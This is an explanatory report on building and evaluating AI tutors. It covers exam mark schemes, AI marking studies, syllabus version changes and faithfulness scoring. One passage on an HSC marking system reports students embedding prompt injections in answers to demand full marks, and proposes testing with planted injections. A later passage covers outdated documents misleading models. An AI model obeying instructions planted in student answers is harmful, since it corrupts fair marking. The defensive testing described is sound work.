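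Labelling single sentences is much harder, because a model has to judge which ones the passages support. The classifier that Shapiro and Lindemann tested missed both of the real errors they wanted it to catch, although it detected simplified versions of some errors. It seems safer to have the model write two parts. The first should use only the passages, and the second, which the student can ask for, appears under a heading such as "Beyond your textbook". The program can then label the whole second part without classifying anything, though outside knowledge can still get into the first.

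The wording of the label also matters. Dartmouth reports that Thesen is exploring a version of NeuroBot TA that would mark answers based on course sources as "highly reliable" while carefully widening what students can ask about. That wording is too strong, because a tutor can misread a good source, as CourseChat did with the advice about cash. "Based on page 84 of your textbook" is more modest and gives the student something to check. It would also be worth testing whether students, especially the night before an exam, notice such labels.

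Some refusals can be avoided without loosening the rules. Students asked NeuroBot TA about course logistics as well as neuroscience, and Thesen recommends adding documents about logistics to the source collection. He also recommends telling students clearly what the tutor can't answer, so they know when to look elsewhere.

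## Matching answers to exam standards

A student preparing for an exam also needs the tutor's answers to earn marks. An answer can follow the textbook exactly and still lose marks because it leaves out a term the examiners require or stops a step too early. Textbooks rarely show how much an answer must include. Exam boards publish this in mark schemes, reports on students' answers and lists of command words, which are verbs such as "explain" or "evaluate" that each require a specific kind of answer.

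### Why true answers lose marks

The short biology question and mark scheme below are based on examiners' comments about a similar International GCSE question. The comments appear in *Examiners' Report June 2024* (2024) from Pearson, the UK's largest awarding body.

> Explain why an enzyme stops working when it gets too hot. (2 marks)
>
> An answer earns one mark for stating that the enzyme denatures and one for stating that its active site (the part that holds the molecule it works on) changes shape.

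| Answer | Marks |
|---|---|
| "The heat denatures the enzyme." | 1 |
| "The heat denatures the enzyme, so its active site changes shape and the molecule no longer fits." | 2 |

Both answers are true, and a good textbook would support both. The first names what happens, while the second also explains what the word means. A tutor that gave the first answer would score perfectly on correctness and faithfulness, but a student who learned it would get half marks.

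The number of marks and the word "explain" both suggest that the question needs more than one fact. In AQA's science GCSEs, "explain" questions are always worth more than one mark, according to AQA's *GCSE Science Virtual communities Support booklet* (2021), with one mark probably for stating something and the rest for the reasons. The booklet ranks four common command words by how demanding they are.

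| Command word | What the answer must do | A common way to lose marks |
|---|---|---|
| Describe | Recall facts, events or processes accurately | Explaining instead |
| Explain | Give reasons and link them logically | Listing points without connecting them |
| Compare | Show how two things are similar or different | Describing one, then the other |
| Evaluate | Weigh evidence for and against, then judge | Leaving out the judgement |

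These definitions aren't universal. The Royal Society of Chemistry warns teachers that UK exam boards use similar command words but define them differently. The *Glossary of key words* from NESA, which runs the school-leaving exam in New South Wales, Australia, says that "evaluate" calls for different responses in mathematics and history. A tutor therefore needs the definitions for its own course.

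Some marks depend on a single word. When Pearson's examiners asked why growers take cuttings from plants, "genetically identical" earned a mark but "identical" didn't. AQA (2018) reports that many students missed a mark for defining a hydrocarbon because they didn't say it contains hydrogen and carbon *only*. A tutor instructed to use simple language may leave out the word that earns the mark.

In calculations, students get part of the credit for their method, so they can earn marks even when the final answer is wrong. One of Pearson's questions, worth three marks, asked students to convert units, work out a magnification and round it to the nearest whole number. A student who did everything except the rounding got two. The unit can also have a separate mark, according to Oxford AQA's *International GCSE Sciences Chemistry, Physics and Biology Command Words* (2015). A tutor that gives only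 the final number leaves out much of what the student needs to practise.

Students can lose marks by adding to a correct answer. AQA's examiners cancelled a mark that some students had earned because the students also wrote something incorrect, such as "vitamins". Oxford AQA warns that students who give more examples than the question asks for may lose marks for correct ones. Chatbots often produce long lists, so a student who imitates one could lose marks this way.

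Questions worth the same number of marks can also require different things. In a Pearson guide for one of its economics courses, a four-mark "explain" question has one mark for knowledge, two for applying it to the case and one for analysis. A four-mark question in QCAA's *Economics marking guide and response* (2025), from the Australian state of Queensland, has one mark for describing an issue and one for explaining it, then the same for a second issue. Neither split can be worked out from an economics textbook.

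The obvious remedy is to add mark schemes and examiners' reports to the source collection, correctly labelled so the search can find them. The tutor also needs to treat official sample answers with care. NESA's *Economics 2025 HSC exam pack* (2025) says that its sample answers show markers the expected scope of a response, and that they may be neither exemplary nor complete.

### A marking system for the Higher School Certificate

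Many practice questions have no official mark scheme, so a program that marks them has to write one. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for the Higher School Certificate (HSC), the New South Wales school-leaving exam that students use to apply to university. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the University of New South Wales (UNSW) built the system with Studitory, an online study platform with over 5,700 registered students. The system marks practice answers, but a tutor could use most of the same steps to decide how deep an explanation should go.

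Their main example is a five-mark economics question about how other countries' trade barriers affect Australia's current account, the record of its trade and income flows with the rest of the world.

1. Match the question to the syllabus. The HSC syllabus contains "learn about" statements, which list content, and "learn to" statements, which list skills. The software compares their vectors with the question's and ranks them by similarity. The best matches then determine the relevant "outcomes", which are broader abilities that students should have by the end of the course. The example matches content on Australia's balance of payments and a skill about discussing the effects of protectionist policies, among others.

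2. Read the command word. The program finds the verb in the question and looks it up in NESA's glossary, where "explain" means to relate cause and effect, to make relationships evident or to provide why and how. The developers also turned some definitions into firm rules, such as that an explanation must contain pairs of causes and effects.

3. Set the number of skills. A question worth up to 5 marks gets one skill, 6 to 10 marks two, 11 to 15 three, and 16 to 20 four. Xu and colleagues derived this rule from seven years of past papers, and a developer can change it. (Their five-mark example has two skills, so they don't seem to apply it strictly.)

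4. Check the coverage of outcomes. The program divides the number of expected outcomes that the chosen statements cover by the total number expected. If a question should test outcomes H4 and H6 but the statements cover only H4, the result is 50%. The program re-ranks or discards sets of statements that score too low.

5. Write the criteria. A language model first lists the evidence that an answer should contain, then describes different levels of quality, using the official descriptions of each performance band. In the example, 4 or 5 marks require clear links between a specific barrier, such as a tariff on iron ore, and a specific part of the current account. An answer gets 2 or 3 if the links are incomplete, and 1 if it only makes vague statements about "less trade". The prompt also includes thirteen official rules. One of them, in NESA's *Marking guideline principles*, is that the quantity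 of information alone does not define high achievement.

6. Mark the answer. The model judges each criterion separately and writes a justification that refers to the syllabus skill. The program saves every intermediate result, so a teacher who disagrees with a mark can find the step that caused it.

The system relies on the syllabus to describe what students need to know, but Xu and colleagues note that a syllabus may name a concept without showing how deeply to study it. They suggest consulting published textbooks in such cases. A tutor therefore seems to need both, because the syllabus sets the limits of the course and the textbook often gives the best indication of depth.

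### How the system compared with a tutor

Xu and colleagues used 47 questions that one human tutor had marked. They set aside ten as possible examples for the models and kept the other 37 for testing. The tutor had worked under time pressure and made a few mistakes, which the researchers accepted as typical of ordinary marking.

The simplest alternative matched the tutor's marks more closely than the six-step system did. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the syllabus, the command words and five marked examples, then asked it to predict the relevant outcomes and mark each answer. GPT-5's agreement with the tutor was 0.81, where 1 means identical marks. The smaller GPT-5-nano came close. Replacing the outcomes with random ones from the syllabus made no clear difference to the smaller model's agreement, although 37 questions are too few to rule out a modest effect.

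This is a problem for a system designed to tie marks to the syllabus. Xu and colleagues suggest that models have already learned a lot about marking, and that training with human ratings makes them good at predicting scores. The five marked examples may also have helped GPT-5 copy this tutor's habits, which would raise its agreement with the tutor without necessarily improving the marks.

The system did better on justifications. Two other language models compared its written reasons with the tutor's for each of the 37 answers and rated the system's better 26 times, with 11 ties and no losses. Against GPT-5's reasons, it had 19 wins, 17 ties and one loss. The judges' instructions drew on the same official marking principles as the system, which probably favoured it. (Model judges have other weaknesses, which matter even more when they measure faithfulness.) The system's justifications also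 shared more wording with the official documents, which is unsurprising because its prompt included them.

A system can find the right official definition and still misapply it. In one case, a four-mark question asked students to discuss the consequences of a worsening current account deficit. One student explained the harmful consequences well but mentioned nothing that might offset them. The human tutor gave the answer 4 marks and called it a model response. The system gave it 1 because its developers had set "discuss" to require both sides of the argument. NESA's definition calls for points "for and/or against", and NESA warns teachers in its glossary to avoid rigid interpretations of command words. Xu and colleagues accept that the rule was incorrect, though they note that teachers disagree about it too and don't claim that the answer deserved all four marks.

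A wrong rule of this kind affects every "discuss" question on the platform. It might do less harm to teaching than to marking, since a student who learns to give both sides will often write a better answer anyway. But on a short question, a student who looks for a second side that the examiners don't require has less time to develop the first.

In another case the system gave a higher mark than the tutor. A student's answer to a question about multinational companies was spelled so badly that the tutor couldn't understand it and gave it 0. The system identified the student's points as tax avoidance and environmental damage, and gave 1 mark out of 4. Xu and colleagues prefer the system's approach, because markers should look for what is correct. But students who practise for exams this way may not find out that a human examiner can't understand their spelling.

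Studitory then put the system into use. Between 31 January and 7 March 2026 it processed 3,166 answers, and people changed the mark on 92 of them, or 2.91%. The other 97% weren't necessarily right, because students and teachers may have disagreed with a mark without changing it. The platform's rating and comment fields were all empty, and nobody had recorded a reason for any of the changes.

Some students tried to cheat by prompt injection, which means writing instructions to the model inside the answer, such as to give full marks. The system gave 0 in every case the researchers observed. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the attempts were found in the logs, where a successful one might look like an ordinary answer with a high mark. A proper test would add known injections to answers of known quality and check whether the marks change.

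Xu and colleagues had marks from only one tutor, so they couldn't compare the system's agreement with the tutor to the agreement between two human markers. About 5,500 teachers mark the real HSC each year, and on average eight of them mark each student's exam, according to NESA's *Exam marking process*.

### Comparing models with two GCSE examiners

A much larger study, *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026), collected 32,534 student answers to 328 questions in English language, mathematics, biology, chemistry and physics. Two qualified examiners marked each answer independently. About 15% of all answers included handwriting or drawings, including 44% of those in mathematics. All three researchers work for Medly AI, a tutoring company, and the questions came from its own mock papers, which imitate official GCSE exams.

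Each model received the question, the mark scheme, the student's answer, an image of any handwriting and a one-line instruction to mark the answer. It returned only a number. The researchers used the lowest reasoning setting that each model offered, to keep marking fast and cheap.

They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which treats large disagreements as much worse than small ones and allows for agreement by chance:

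κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two markers) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose two examiners mark four answers to a two-mark question. The first gives 0, 1, 2 and 2, and the second gives 0, 1, 2 and 1. They differ by one mark on the last answer, so the average squared difference is 0.25. The difference expected by chance comes from pairing each of the first examiner's marks with each of the second's. The squared differences of these 16 pairs add up to 20, an average of 1.25. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.25/1.25, or 0.8. If the second examiner had given the last answer 0 instead, the disagreement would be two marks and kappa would fall to 0.38. A kappa of 1 means identical marks, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

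Fox and colleagues calculated kappa for each question, then averaged the results, giving more weight to questions worth more marks. For each model, they averaged its agreement with each of the two examiners. The table shows the best model in each subject. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two kappas.

| Subject | Best model | Model with examiners | Examiners with each other | Range for the gap |
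|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.04 to 0.14 |
| Mathematics | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Science | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.04 to 0.07 |

These are strong results for general models with a one-line prompt. Most models came close to the examiners' level of agreement, and larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones. Marking 1,000 papers cost between $1 and $120. In English, the models differed more in harshness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 26B were the harshest, and GPT-5.5 was among the most neutral. A student could get a lower mark for the same essay just because the tutor's developer had switched models.

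The best models don't necessarily mark better than examiners, because a model can agree with two examiners more than they agree with each other and still be less accurate than one of them. Suppose an essay deserves 20 marks out of 40, and the first examiner correctly gives it 20, the second gives 26 and the model gives 23. The examiners are six marks apart, while the model is only three marks from each of them. If this happened on every essay, the model would always have the closer agreement despite never giving the right mark.

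The models didn't have the examiners' marks, so they couldn't deliberately choose a mark between them. But a model can get much the same result by giving the mark that a typical examiner would give. Suppose the examiners' and the model's marks all vary independently around that typical mark, with variance v for each examiner and m for the model. The average squared difference is then 2v between the two examiners and v + m between an examiner and the model. For the model to agree with an examiner more closely than the other examiner does, its marks only have to vary less than an examiner's (m < v).

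Consistent marking is useful in itself, especially for essays, where examiners disagree a lot. But the typical mark may not be the right one. If examiners and models are both too generous to fluent writing with little content, their marks will agree closely but be too high. A better test of accuracy would compare the models' marks with those a panel of senior examiners agreed on after discussion.

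The English result comes from only 899 answers to eight questions, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that two examiners can't represent examiners in general. They also chose the best model in each subject using the same answers they scored it on, which tends to inflate its score slightly. The models always had a mark scheme, so the study doesn't show how well they would mark a textbook exercise without one, which is the problem the HSC system is meant to solve.

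### Finding the right standard

A system that writes its own mark scheme first has to match the question to the right part of the syllabus, as in the first step of the HSC system. If it picks a neighbouring syllabus statement, the whole mark scheme may be based on the wrong skill. *Scaling Item-to-Standard Alignment with Large Language Models* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Razavi and Powers, 2025) tested how well models do this with 3,011 mathematics and reading questions for American pupils from kindergarten to grade 5 (about ages 5 to 11). Subject experts had already matched each question to one skill.

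In their first test, a model had to decide whether a question matched a skill. The researchers paired each question with its correct skill and three wrong ones, which made 12,044 pairs. One wrong skill came from the other subject, one from a different area of the same subject, and one from the same area. For example, the correct skill for a question about a point on a number line is understanding fractions on a number line, and the closest wrong one is expressing whole numbers as fractions.

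GPT-4o-mini judged between 77% and 93% of pairs correctly, depending on the grade and subject. Three-quarters of the pairs were mismatched, so a program that rejected every pair would score 75%. The model easily rejected skills from the other subject. For wrong skills from the same area, its accuracy fell to 45% in its worst grade for mathematics and 49% in its worst grade for reading, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

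A stricter prompt that required very clear evidence for a match raised these lowest scores to 54% and 71%, but it also made the model reject more of the correct matches. The researchers created the wrong pairs automatically, so the model may have been right to accept a few of them.

Next, the model had to choose the correct skill from all 12 to 36 listed for the grade and subject. It succeeded for 81% of grade 2 mathematics questions but only 39% of grade 3 reading questions. Reading skills overlap more than mathematics skills do. For example, one grade 5 question asked what "tragic" meant in a passage, and the model chose a skill about general strategies for learning words instead of the one about using context clues. Both describe what the pupil is doing, but a teacher who wanted practice with context clues would need the question labelled with that skill.

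Using embedding search to cut the list to 15 skills usually raised accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 80% to 88% in kindergarten mathematics and from 39% to 44% in grade 3 reading. A stronger model, GPT-4o, reached 92% and 49% with the same shorter lists. But in grade 5 reading, the filter lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 69% to 62%, presumably because it sometimes removed the correct skill from the list.

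These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. The pattern is still a warning for AI tutors, because two skills with nearly the same wording may require different methods or levels of detail. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues suggest using models to narrow the choice and having people decide the close cases. Teachers could do this for a tutor by matching each textbook exercise to a syllabus statement before the course begins.

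### Marking well and teaching to the standard

Being good at marking doesn't necessarily make a tutor good at teaching. Marking requires recognising whether an answer meets the standard, usually with the mark scheme at hand. To teach to that standard, the tutor has to help a student write such an answer alone, weeks later, to a question that neither has seen before.

Nearly all the evidence is about marking. Xu and colleagues say they did not set out to measure learning, and Fox and colleagues had models produce only a mark, with no feedback. Good marking helps with teaching, because a tutor can't point out a missing step that it fails to detect. But a tutor that detects the step could simply supply it, and the student would then read a good answer without practising how to write one.

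There is a little evidence that course documents help a model produce material for the right course. *Automated Generation of Curriculum-Aligned Multiple-Choice Questions for Malaysian Secondary Mathematics* compared four ways of having GPT-4o write 100 questions on rational numbers. Two searched a chapter of teachers' notes and two used no documents. The questions' average similarity to the official teaching plan was 0.86 and 0.89 for the methods that used the notes, and 0.58 and 0.55 for the others.

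The second check was whether a model could answer each question from the plan alone. It could answer 92% and 96% of the questions from the methods that used the notes, but only 15% and 12% of the questions from the other methods. This is an odd test, because the plan is a one-page list of learning objectives and doesn't explain how to solve anything. Both checks mostly measure whether a question is on the right topic. Neither shows whether it has the right difficulty, and no teachers or students took part.

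A tutor could follow much of the advice that exam boards give on teaching students to meet the standard. AQA suggests that students first describe something, such as the trend in a graph, and then explain it, so that they see the difference. It also suggests underlining the linking words in an explanation. For the enzyme question, a tutor could ask the student to try first, confirm that "denatures" is worth one mark, and then ask what happens to the enzyme's shape. This would probably work better than showing the two-mark answer immediately, but none of these studies tested it.

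Too much attention to the mark scheme can also lower students' marks. HSC markers advise economics students to engage with the question instead of presenting a prepared response, and AQA's examiners found that some students did worse because they followed a structure their school used for every answer. A tutor that drilled the same four-sentence explanation into every student could cause this problem on a larger scale.

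Researchers could test whether a tutor teaches to the exam standard by randomly giving some students a tutor with the course's mark schemes and others the same tutor without them. Afterwards, all of them would answer new questions without help, and examiners who didn't know which tutor each student had used would mark the answers. Including some questions in an unfamiliar format would show whether the students had learned the subject or only the usual wording.

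## Keeping the tutor current when the curriculum changes

Courses change, so a tutor that is reliable this year may mislead students next year if nobody updates it. The changes range from one corrected word to a new syllabus.

### What changes in a course

The smallest changes are corrections. In November 2026, NESA's *Record of changes*, the official log for syllabuses in New South Wales, listed 23 updates from the previous six months. One changed "graphics and multimedia" to "graphics or multimedia" in a learning outcome. A tutor with the old wording would tell students to cover both. Another added a missing stanza to a poem in a set collection. A tutor with the old file might tell a student who quotes that stanza that it isn't in the poem.

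A new edition of a textbook often has much the same content on different pages. A tutor that still uses the old edition can explain something correctly but cite the wrong page, so the student can't check the explanation. Mark schemes change with every exam, and examiners may start to require a particular term.

Some official notices mark changes with formatting that software can miss. SCSA, the Western Australian curriculum authority, strikes through deleted text and puts revised text in italics in its *Mathematics Essential General Year 12 Summary of minor syllabus changes for 2027*. Plain text extraction usually loses this formatting, so the deleted text could enter the tutor's collection as if it were current.

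A new syllabus changes much more. New South Wales is replacing its senior mathematics courses, including Mathematics Advanced, a calculus-based course. The NSW Department of Education's *Mathematics Advanced 11–12 Syllabus (2024)* describes the content changes as minor, but Intuition, a company that sells tuition for the new course, calls them the biggest strengthening of the course in recent history. Intuition's topic-by-topic comparison, *New NSW HSC Maths Syllabus 2026*, shows that correlation and regression (measuring how closely two quantities are related and fitting a line to them) have left the course, and that graph transformations have moved from Year 12 to Year 11. An outdated tutor would give students practice on correlation that they no longer need for the course, and would tell Year 11 students to leave graph transformations until Year 12.

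England is at an earlier stage. On 30 November 2026, the government opened a consultation on a new national curriculum and the first group of revised GCSEs (Department for Education, *Education for all*, 2026). The government aims to publish the final curriculum in spring 2027 for first teaching in September 2028, according to *Curriculum review and Post-16 education changes*, a summary by the exam board Eduqas. Schools would start teaching the new GCSEs in two phases, in 2029 and 2030.

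For now, the main risk in England is that a tutor will answer from a draft curriculum instead of the current one. If a teacher uploads the new documents early, current GCSE students could get content that won't be in their exams. The dates may also change, since the education magazine Tes reported in October that the consultation was delayed (*National curriculum consultation delayed until 'later this year'*, 2026). The government has promised a machine-readable curriculum in its announcement *New curriculum to give young people the skills for life and work*. This should make it easier for developers to compare versions and load them into a tutor.

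### Two groups of students, two syllabuses

Schools usually introduce a new syllabus one year group at a time. In New South Wales, Year 11 students started the new mathematics syllabuses at the start of 2026, while Year 12 students continued with the old ones, according to NESA's *Syllabus development for Mathematics Stage 6*. The last exams on the old syllabuses are in 2026 (Medianet, 2026), and the first on the new ones are in 2027.

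The two groups overlap in Term 4, which starts in October, when the 2027 exam group begins its Year 12 course while the 2026 group sits its written exams. The tutor therefore needs the year of the student's exam, because "Year 12 Mathematics Advanced" could refer to either syllabus.

Suppose a student from each group asks, "How do I find the future value of an annuity?" An annuity is a series of regular payments, and its future value is what they grow to with interest. In this example, the payments are $1,000 at the end of each year for three years, and the interest rate is 5% a year.

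The old syllabus has students use a table of interest factors. The factor for three payments at 5% is 3.1525, so the answer is 1,000 × 3.1525, or $3,152.50. According to Intuition, the new Advanced course drops these tables and treats the payments as a series. The last payment earns no interest, the second earns one year's and the first earns two years', so the total is

1,000 × (1 + 1.05 + 1.05²) = $3,152.50.

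Both methods are correct, but the table method doesn't fit the 2027 course. A search through both syllabuses might return these passages. The similarity scores are invented for this example.

| Passage | Similarity | Course | First exam | Last exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the factor in the table and multiply | 0.86 | Advanced | 2020 | 2026 |
| Use a table or a calculator | 0.84 | Standard 2 | 2027 | Not set |
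| Add the payments as a geometric series | 0.81 | Advanced | 2027 | Not set |

The students typed the same question, so an unfiltered search ranks the passages the same way for both. If the tutor uses only the top passage, the 2027 student gets the old method. If it uses all three, it may mix the methods.

To prevent this, the program can keep only the passages for the student's course whose range of exam years includes the year of the student's exam. The 2026 student then gets only the first passage and the 2027 student only the third. A student with an exam in 2028 also gets the third, because its range includes that year. As in the Cameroonian experiment, the filter should run before the search.

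A tutor needs separate syllabus changeover dates for each subject. New South Wales will first examine its new Physics and Biology syllabuses in 2028, but its new Chemistry syllabus in 2029, according to NESA's *New Year 11-12 Science syllabuses build skills for the real world*. A student who takes both Physics and Chemistry exams in 2028 therefore needs the new Physics syllabus and the old Chemistry one.

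Small amendments may need dates too. NESA's *Record of changes for Mathematics Advanced* describes amendments from November 2019. The changes to Year 12 content applied to the 2020 exams, but the changes to Year 11 content applied only from 2021, presumably because students sitting the 2020 exams had already finished Year 11.

Filtering is not enough when a topic has left the course. Suppose a 2027 Advanced student asks whether correlation will be in the exam. NESA's *Mathematics Standard 11–12 Syllabus (2024)* (2024) still includes the topic for Standard 2, but the filter correctly excludes that course and the old Advanced one. The search then finds nothing, which could mean that NESA removed the topic or that the developer forgot to load it. A syllabus lists only what students must learn, but the developer can add a short note, labelled for exams from 2027, saying that correlation and regression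 are no longer in the Advanced course.

### Updating the tutor step by step

1. List the changes. Someone compares the old and new official documents and records every addition, removal, move and change of wording. Commercial summaries can help but need checking. For example, Intuition's table of Year 11 topics for the Extension 1 course has "Year 12" in its title.

2. Replace the passages. The developer prepares the new material, labels it with its course and exam years, and adds notes about removed topics. If only a few sentences have changed, it may be enough to replace the passages that contain them, along with any summaries based on those passages.

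3. Rebuild the index. The program computes vectors for the new passages and updates the keyword index, since an old passage left in either index can still reach students. If the developer also switches to another embedding model, the program must recompute every vector in the collection, because vectors from different models aren't comparable.

4. Retire the old version. While older students still need it, the developer should give it a last exam year instead of deleting it. After the final exam and any resits, it can move to an archive that the tutor doesn't search. The archive lets the school investigate later complaints about old answers.

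5. Clear saved answers. Some systems store replies to common questions to save time and money, and a stored reply can reach the student without any new search. The same problem affects saved quizzes, mark schemes and summaries of earlier conversations. Settings based on old exams also need review. Xu and colleagues, for instance, based part of their HSC marking system on past papers, and a new syllabus starts with none.

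6. Retest the tutor for each group of students before releasing the update.

Finishing course updates early helps. Atomi, an Australian study platform, released its new Year 12 English and mathematics courses in Term 3 of 2026, a term before schools had to start using the new syllabuses. Arrowsmith, in *What's ready for the new HSC syllabuses Year 12 English and Maths*, explains that this gives teachers time to plan. It would also give them time to find mistakes.

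Developers can automate some of these steps. *Agentic Education* (2026) describes a course that teaches people to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When a learner starts, an AI agent checks whether the lessons cover the version of Claude Code on the learner's computer. If they don't, it researches the new features and updates the lessons. It leaves existing steps and their numbers alone, so learners who are halfway through don't lose their place. Automatic updating makes sense for software that changes every few days. An exam course changes less often and a mistake harms students more, so it seems better to detect changes automatically and have a teacher approve the new content.

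### Why deleting a topic doesn't make the model forget it

Deleting passages removes them from the search but leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A tutor with no passages on correlation can still explain it, write exercises about it and claim it will be in the exam. The model probably learned from many websites and past papers for the old syllabus, and from far fewer for the new one.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) give some evidence in *Stale-Document Poisoning* that models lag behind recent changes. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and online platforms' policies in which official guidance or rules had changed. When given no documents, all twelve models in their main test did very well on medical changes that were years old. On recent medical changes, accuracy fell to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5, 76% for GPT-4o and 61% for a small Qwen model. The recent questions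 may also have been harder, so the age of the changes may not explain the whole difference.

A note about each removed topic helps with this problem too, because it gives the model a current statement to follow. The tutor could still explain correlation to a curious student, as long as it makes clear that the topic won't be in the exam.

### What studies have found about old passages

An outdated passage can make a model get a question wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly. Ahmed and colleagues took questions that models answered correctly on their own and added one outdated document. Without an instruction to follow the document, a Qwen model then got 37% of these questions wrong and a Llama model 30%. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the error rates rose to 75% and 66%. Schools often give textbook tutors a similar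 instruction, so an outdated page left in the material is especially likely to mislead them. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, also abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing an outdated document.

Putting a date on the document helped only a little. For 50 of the changes, Ahmed and colleagues gave models the old guidance and asked about one date when it was valid and one when it wasn't. With the dates alone, the models rarely changed their answers correctly. When the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model did so in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less. A tutor should therefore give the model the last exam year in plain words along with the passage, in case the filter fails.

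Favouring newer documents in the search is a weaker solution. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested search on current and old versions of Wikipedia articles. Ordinary search returned an outdated document among the top five for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Scoring newer documents higher reduced the share of questions with an outdated document to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70%. In a school where two exam groups follow different syllabuses, favouring the newest would also give the older students the wrong one.

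Filtering by version works much better. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) tested several systems on 882 versions of software documents and 355 versions of five British laws. For one question about version 2.0 of a programming library, ordinary search ranked the page for 2.0 last of seven. The table shows the range of accuracy across four language models.

| Search method | Software documents | British laws |
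|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 34–58% | 21–26% |
| Search limited to the right version | 79–87% | 65–70% |
| The same, plus notes on what changed | 84–94% | 68–75% |

The laws are probably the better comparison for syllabuses, since amendments often change a few words in a long and repetitive text. Stuhlmann and colleagues stored the versions in a graph, but with one model on the software documents, ordinary labels did almost as well (85.5%) as the graph without its change notes (86.1%). The change notes had little effect on questions about content, but on the software documents they raised accuracy by an average of 28 points for questions about changes that no document stated. A topic that has disappeared from a syllabus is a similar case.

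These systems worked out the version from the question, but a tutor should take the exam year, like the exam level, from the student's enrolment. Ordinary code should then compare the years, because search models do this poorly. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *MRAG*, changed the dates or time conditions in questions so that they no longer matched the source's wording but still had the same answers. The right evidence then ranked first for only 20.3% of questions, down from 45.0%. Similarly, when a student asks about a 2028 exam, the search may miss a syllabus described as "first examined in 2027".

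These measurements all come from outside the classroom, using medical guidance, laws, software manuals, platform policies and Wikipedia. None of these studies tested a tutor during a change of syllabus.

### When the supplier changes the model

A tutor's answers can also change when the textbook stays the same. The company that supplies the language model may retire or replace it, and the new model may follow the textbook less closely, refuse more questions or mark more harshly.

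A setting that helps one model can harm another. Ouyang and colleagues gave three models one current passage and one outdated passage, and tested both orders. The table shows the share of fully correct answers.

| Model | Current passage first | Outdated passage first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42% | 70% |

A developer who put the current passage first to suit the large Llama model, then switched to Qwen to save money, would see accuracy fall from 90% to 42%. Reversing the order of the passages would recover more than half of the loss. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive to order, but a developer would need to test them to know.

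Schools can ask the supplier to keep a fixed version of the model for the school year and to give notice before replacing it. It is also better not to change the model and the syllabus in the same week, because that makes it hard to tell which change caused a new mistake.

### A retest with 160 questions

A school could test an update with 40 syllabus statements that have changed and 40 that haven't. The changed ones might be 12 removals, 12 additions, 8 topics that moved to another year and 8 new methods or wordings. For each statement, a teacher writes a question as a student might type it. Each question about a changed statement needs two model answers, one for the 2026 exam and one for the 2027 exam. For a removed topic, the 2027 answer is that the topic is no longer in the course.

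The tester asks all 80 questions twice, once as a 2026 student and once as a 2027 student, for a total of 160. Each question needs a new conversation so that earlier answers don't affect it. The tester records the passages the tutor received and the answer it gave. The unchanged statements serve as a control, because a curriculum update shouldn't affect them. The tester also runs the test before the update to get a baseline.

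Here are some possible results, as numbers of correct answers, for a tutor that normally gets about 95% right.

| Changed, 2026 students (of 40) | Changed, 2027 students (of 40) | Unchanged, both groups (of 80) | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 38 | 76 | The update worked |
| 38 | 11 | 76 | New students still get old material, saved answers or the model's stored knowledge |
| 11 | 38 | 76 | Someone retired the old syllabus too early, or the tutor always uses the newest |
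| 23 | 21 | 76 | The exam-year filter isn't working, so the search mixes the versions |
| 27 | 26 | 52 | A general fault, such as a damaged index, a changed prompt or a new model |

The recorded passages help narrow down the cause. If 2027 students received old passages, the labels or the filter are wrong. If they received the right passages but got the old answer, the model is probably relying on what it learned in training. If the tutor repeated an earlier answer word for word without searching, somebody forgot to clear the saved answers. Failures only on new topics suggest missing passages, while failures only on removed topics suggest that the notes about those topics are missing or that the model ignores those notes.

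Small differences may be due to chance. A tutor that gets 5% of questions wrong would make two mistakes in 40 on average, and six or more only about 1% of the time. Six mistakes in one of the groups of 40 is therefore a good reason to delay the release. A perfect score doesn't prove the update is flawless, since a tutor that gets 7% of such questions wrong would still answer all 40 correctly about one time in twenty.

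The same 160 questions can test a new model. The tester keeps the same passages, labels and prompt and changes only the model, so any clear drop in the score points to the model or to settings that no longer suit it. If the supplier's deadline forces the model and syllabus to change together, the tester can first run the questions on the new syllabus with the old model, then switch models and run them again.

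## How faithfulness to the course is measured

A teacher can mark 160 answers in a test like this, but developers who compare many versions of a tutor usually use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. A common method is RAGAS (Retrieval Augmented Generation Assessment), which Es, James and colleagues introduced in *Ragas* (2023). Its faithfulness score doesn't require a reference answer, so a developer can compute it for any question.

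### From an answer to a score

RAGAS measures faithfulness in three steps.

1. Split the answer. The judge breaks it into short statements that each make one claim.
2. Check the claims. For each one, the judge decides whether it follows from the passages that the tutor received.
3. Divide. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims.

Take the earlier question about the boiling point of water on top of Mount Everest. The textbook passage gives the boiling point at sea level and states that air pressure and boiling point both fall with height. Suppose the tutor's answer contains five claims.

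| Claim | Does the passage support it? |
|---|---|
| Water boils at 100 °C at sea level | Yes |
| The air pressure is lower higher up | Yes |
| Water boils at a lower temperature higher up | Yes |
| Water on top of Everest boils below 100 °C | Yes |
| It boils there at about 70 °C | No |

The passage supports four of the five claims, so faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8. A strict judge might reject the fourth claim because the passage never mentions Everest, which would lower the score to 0.6.

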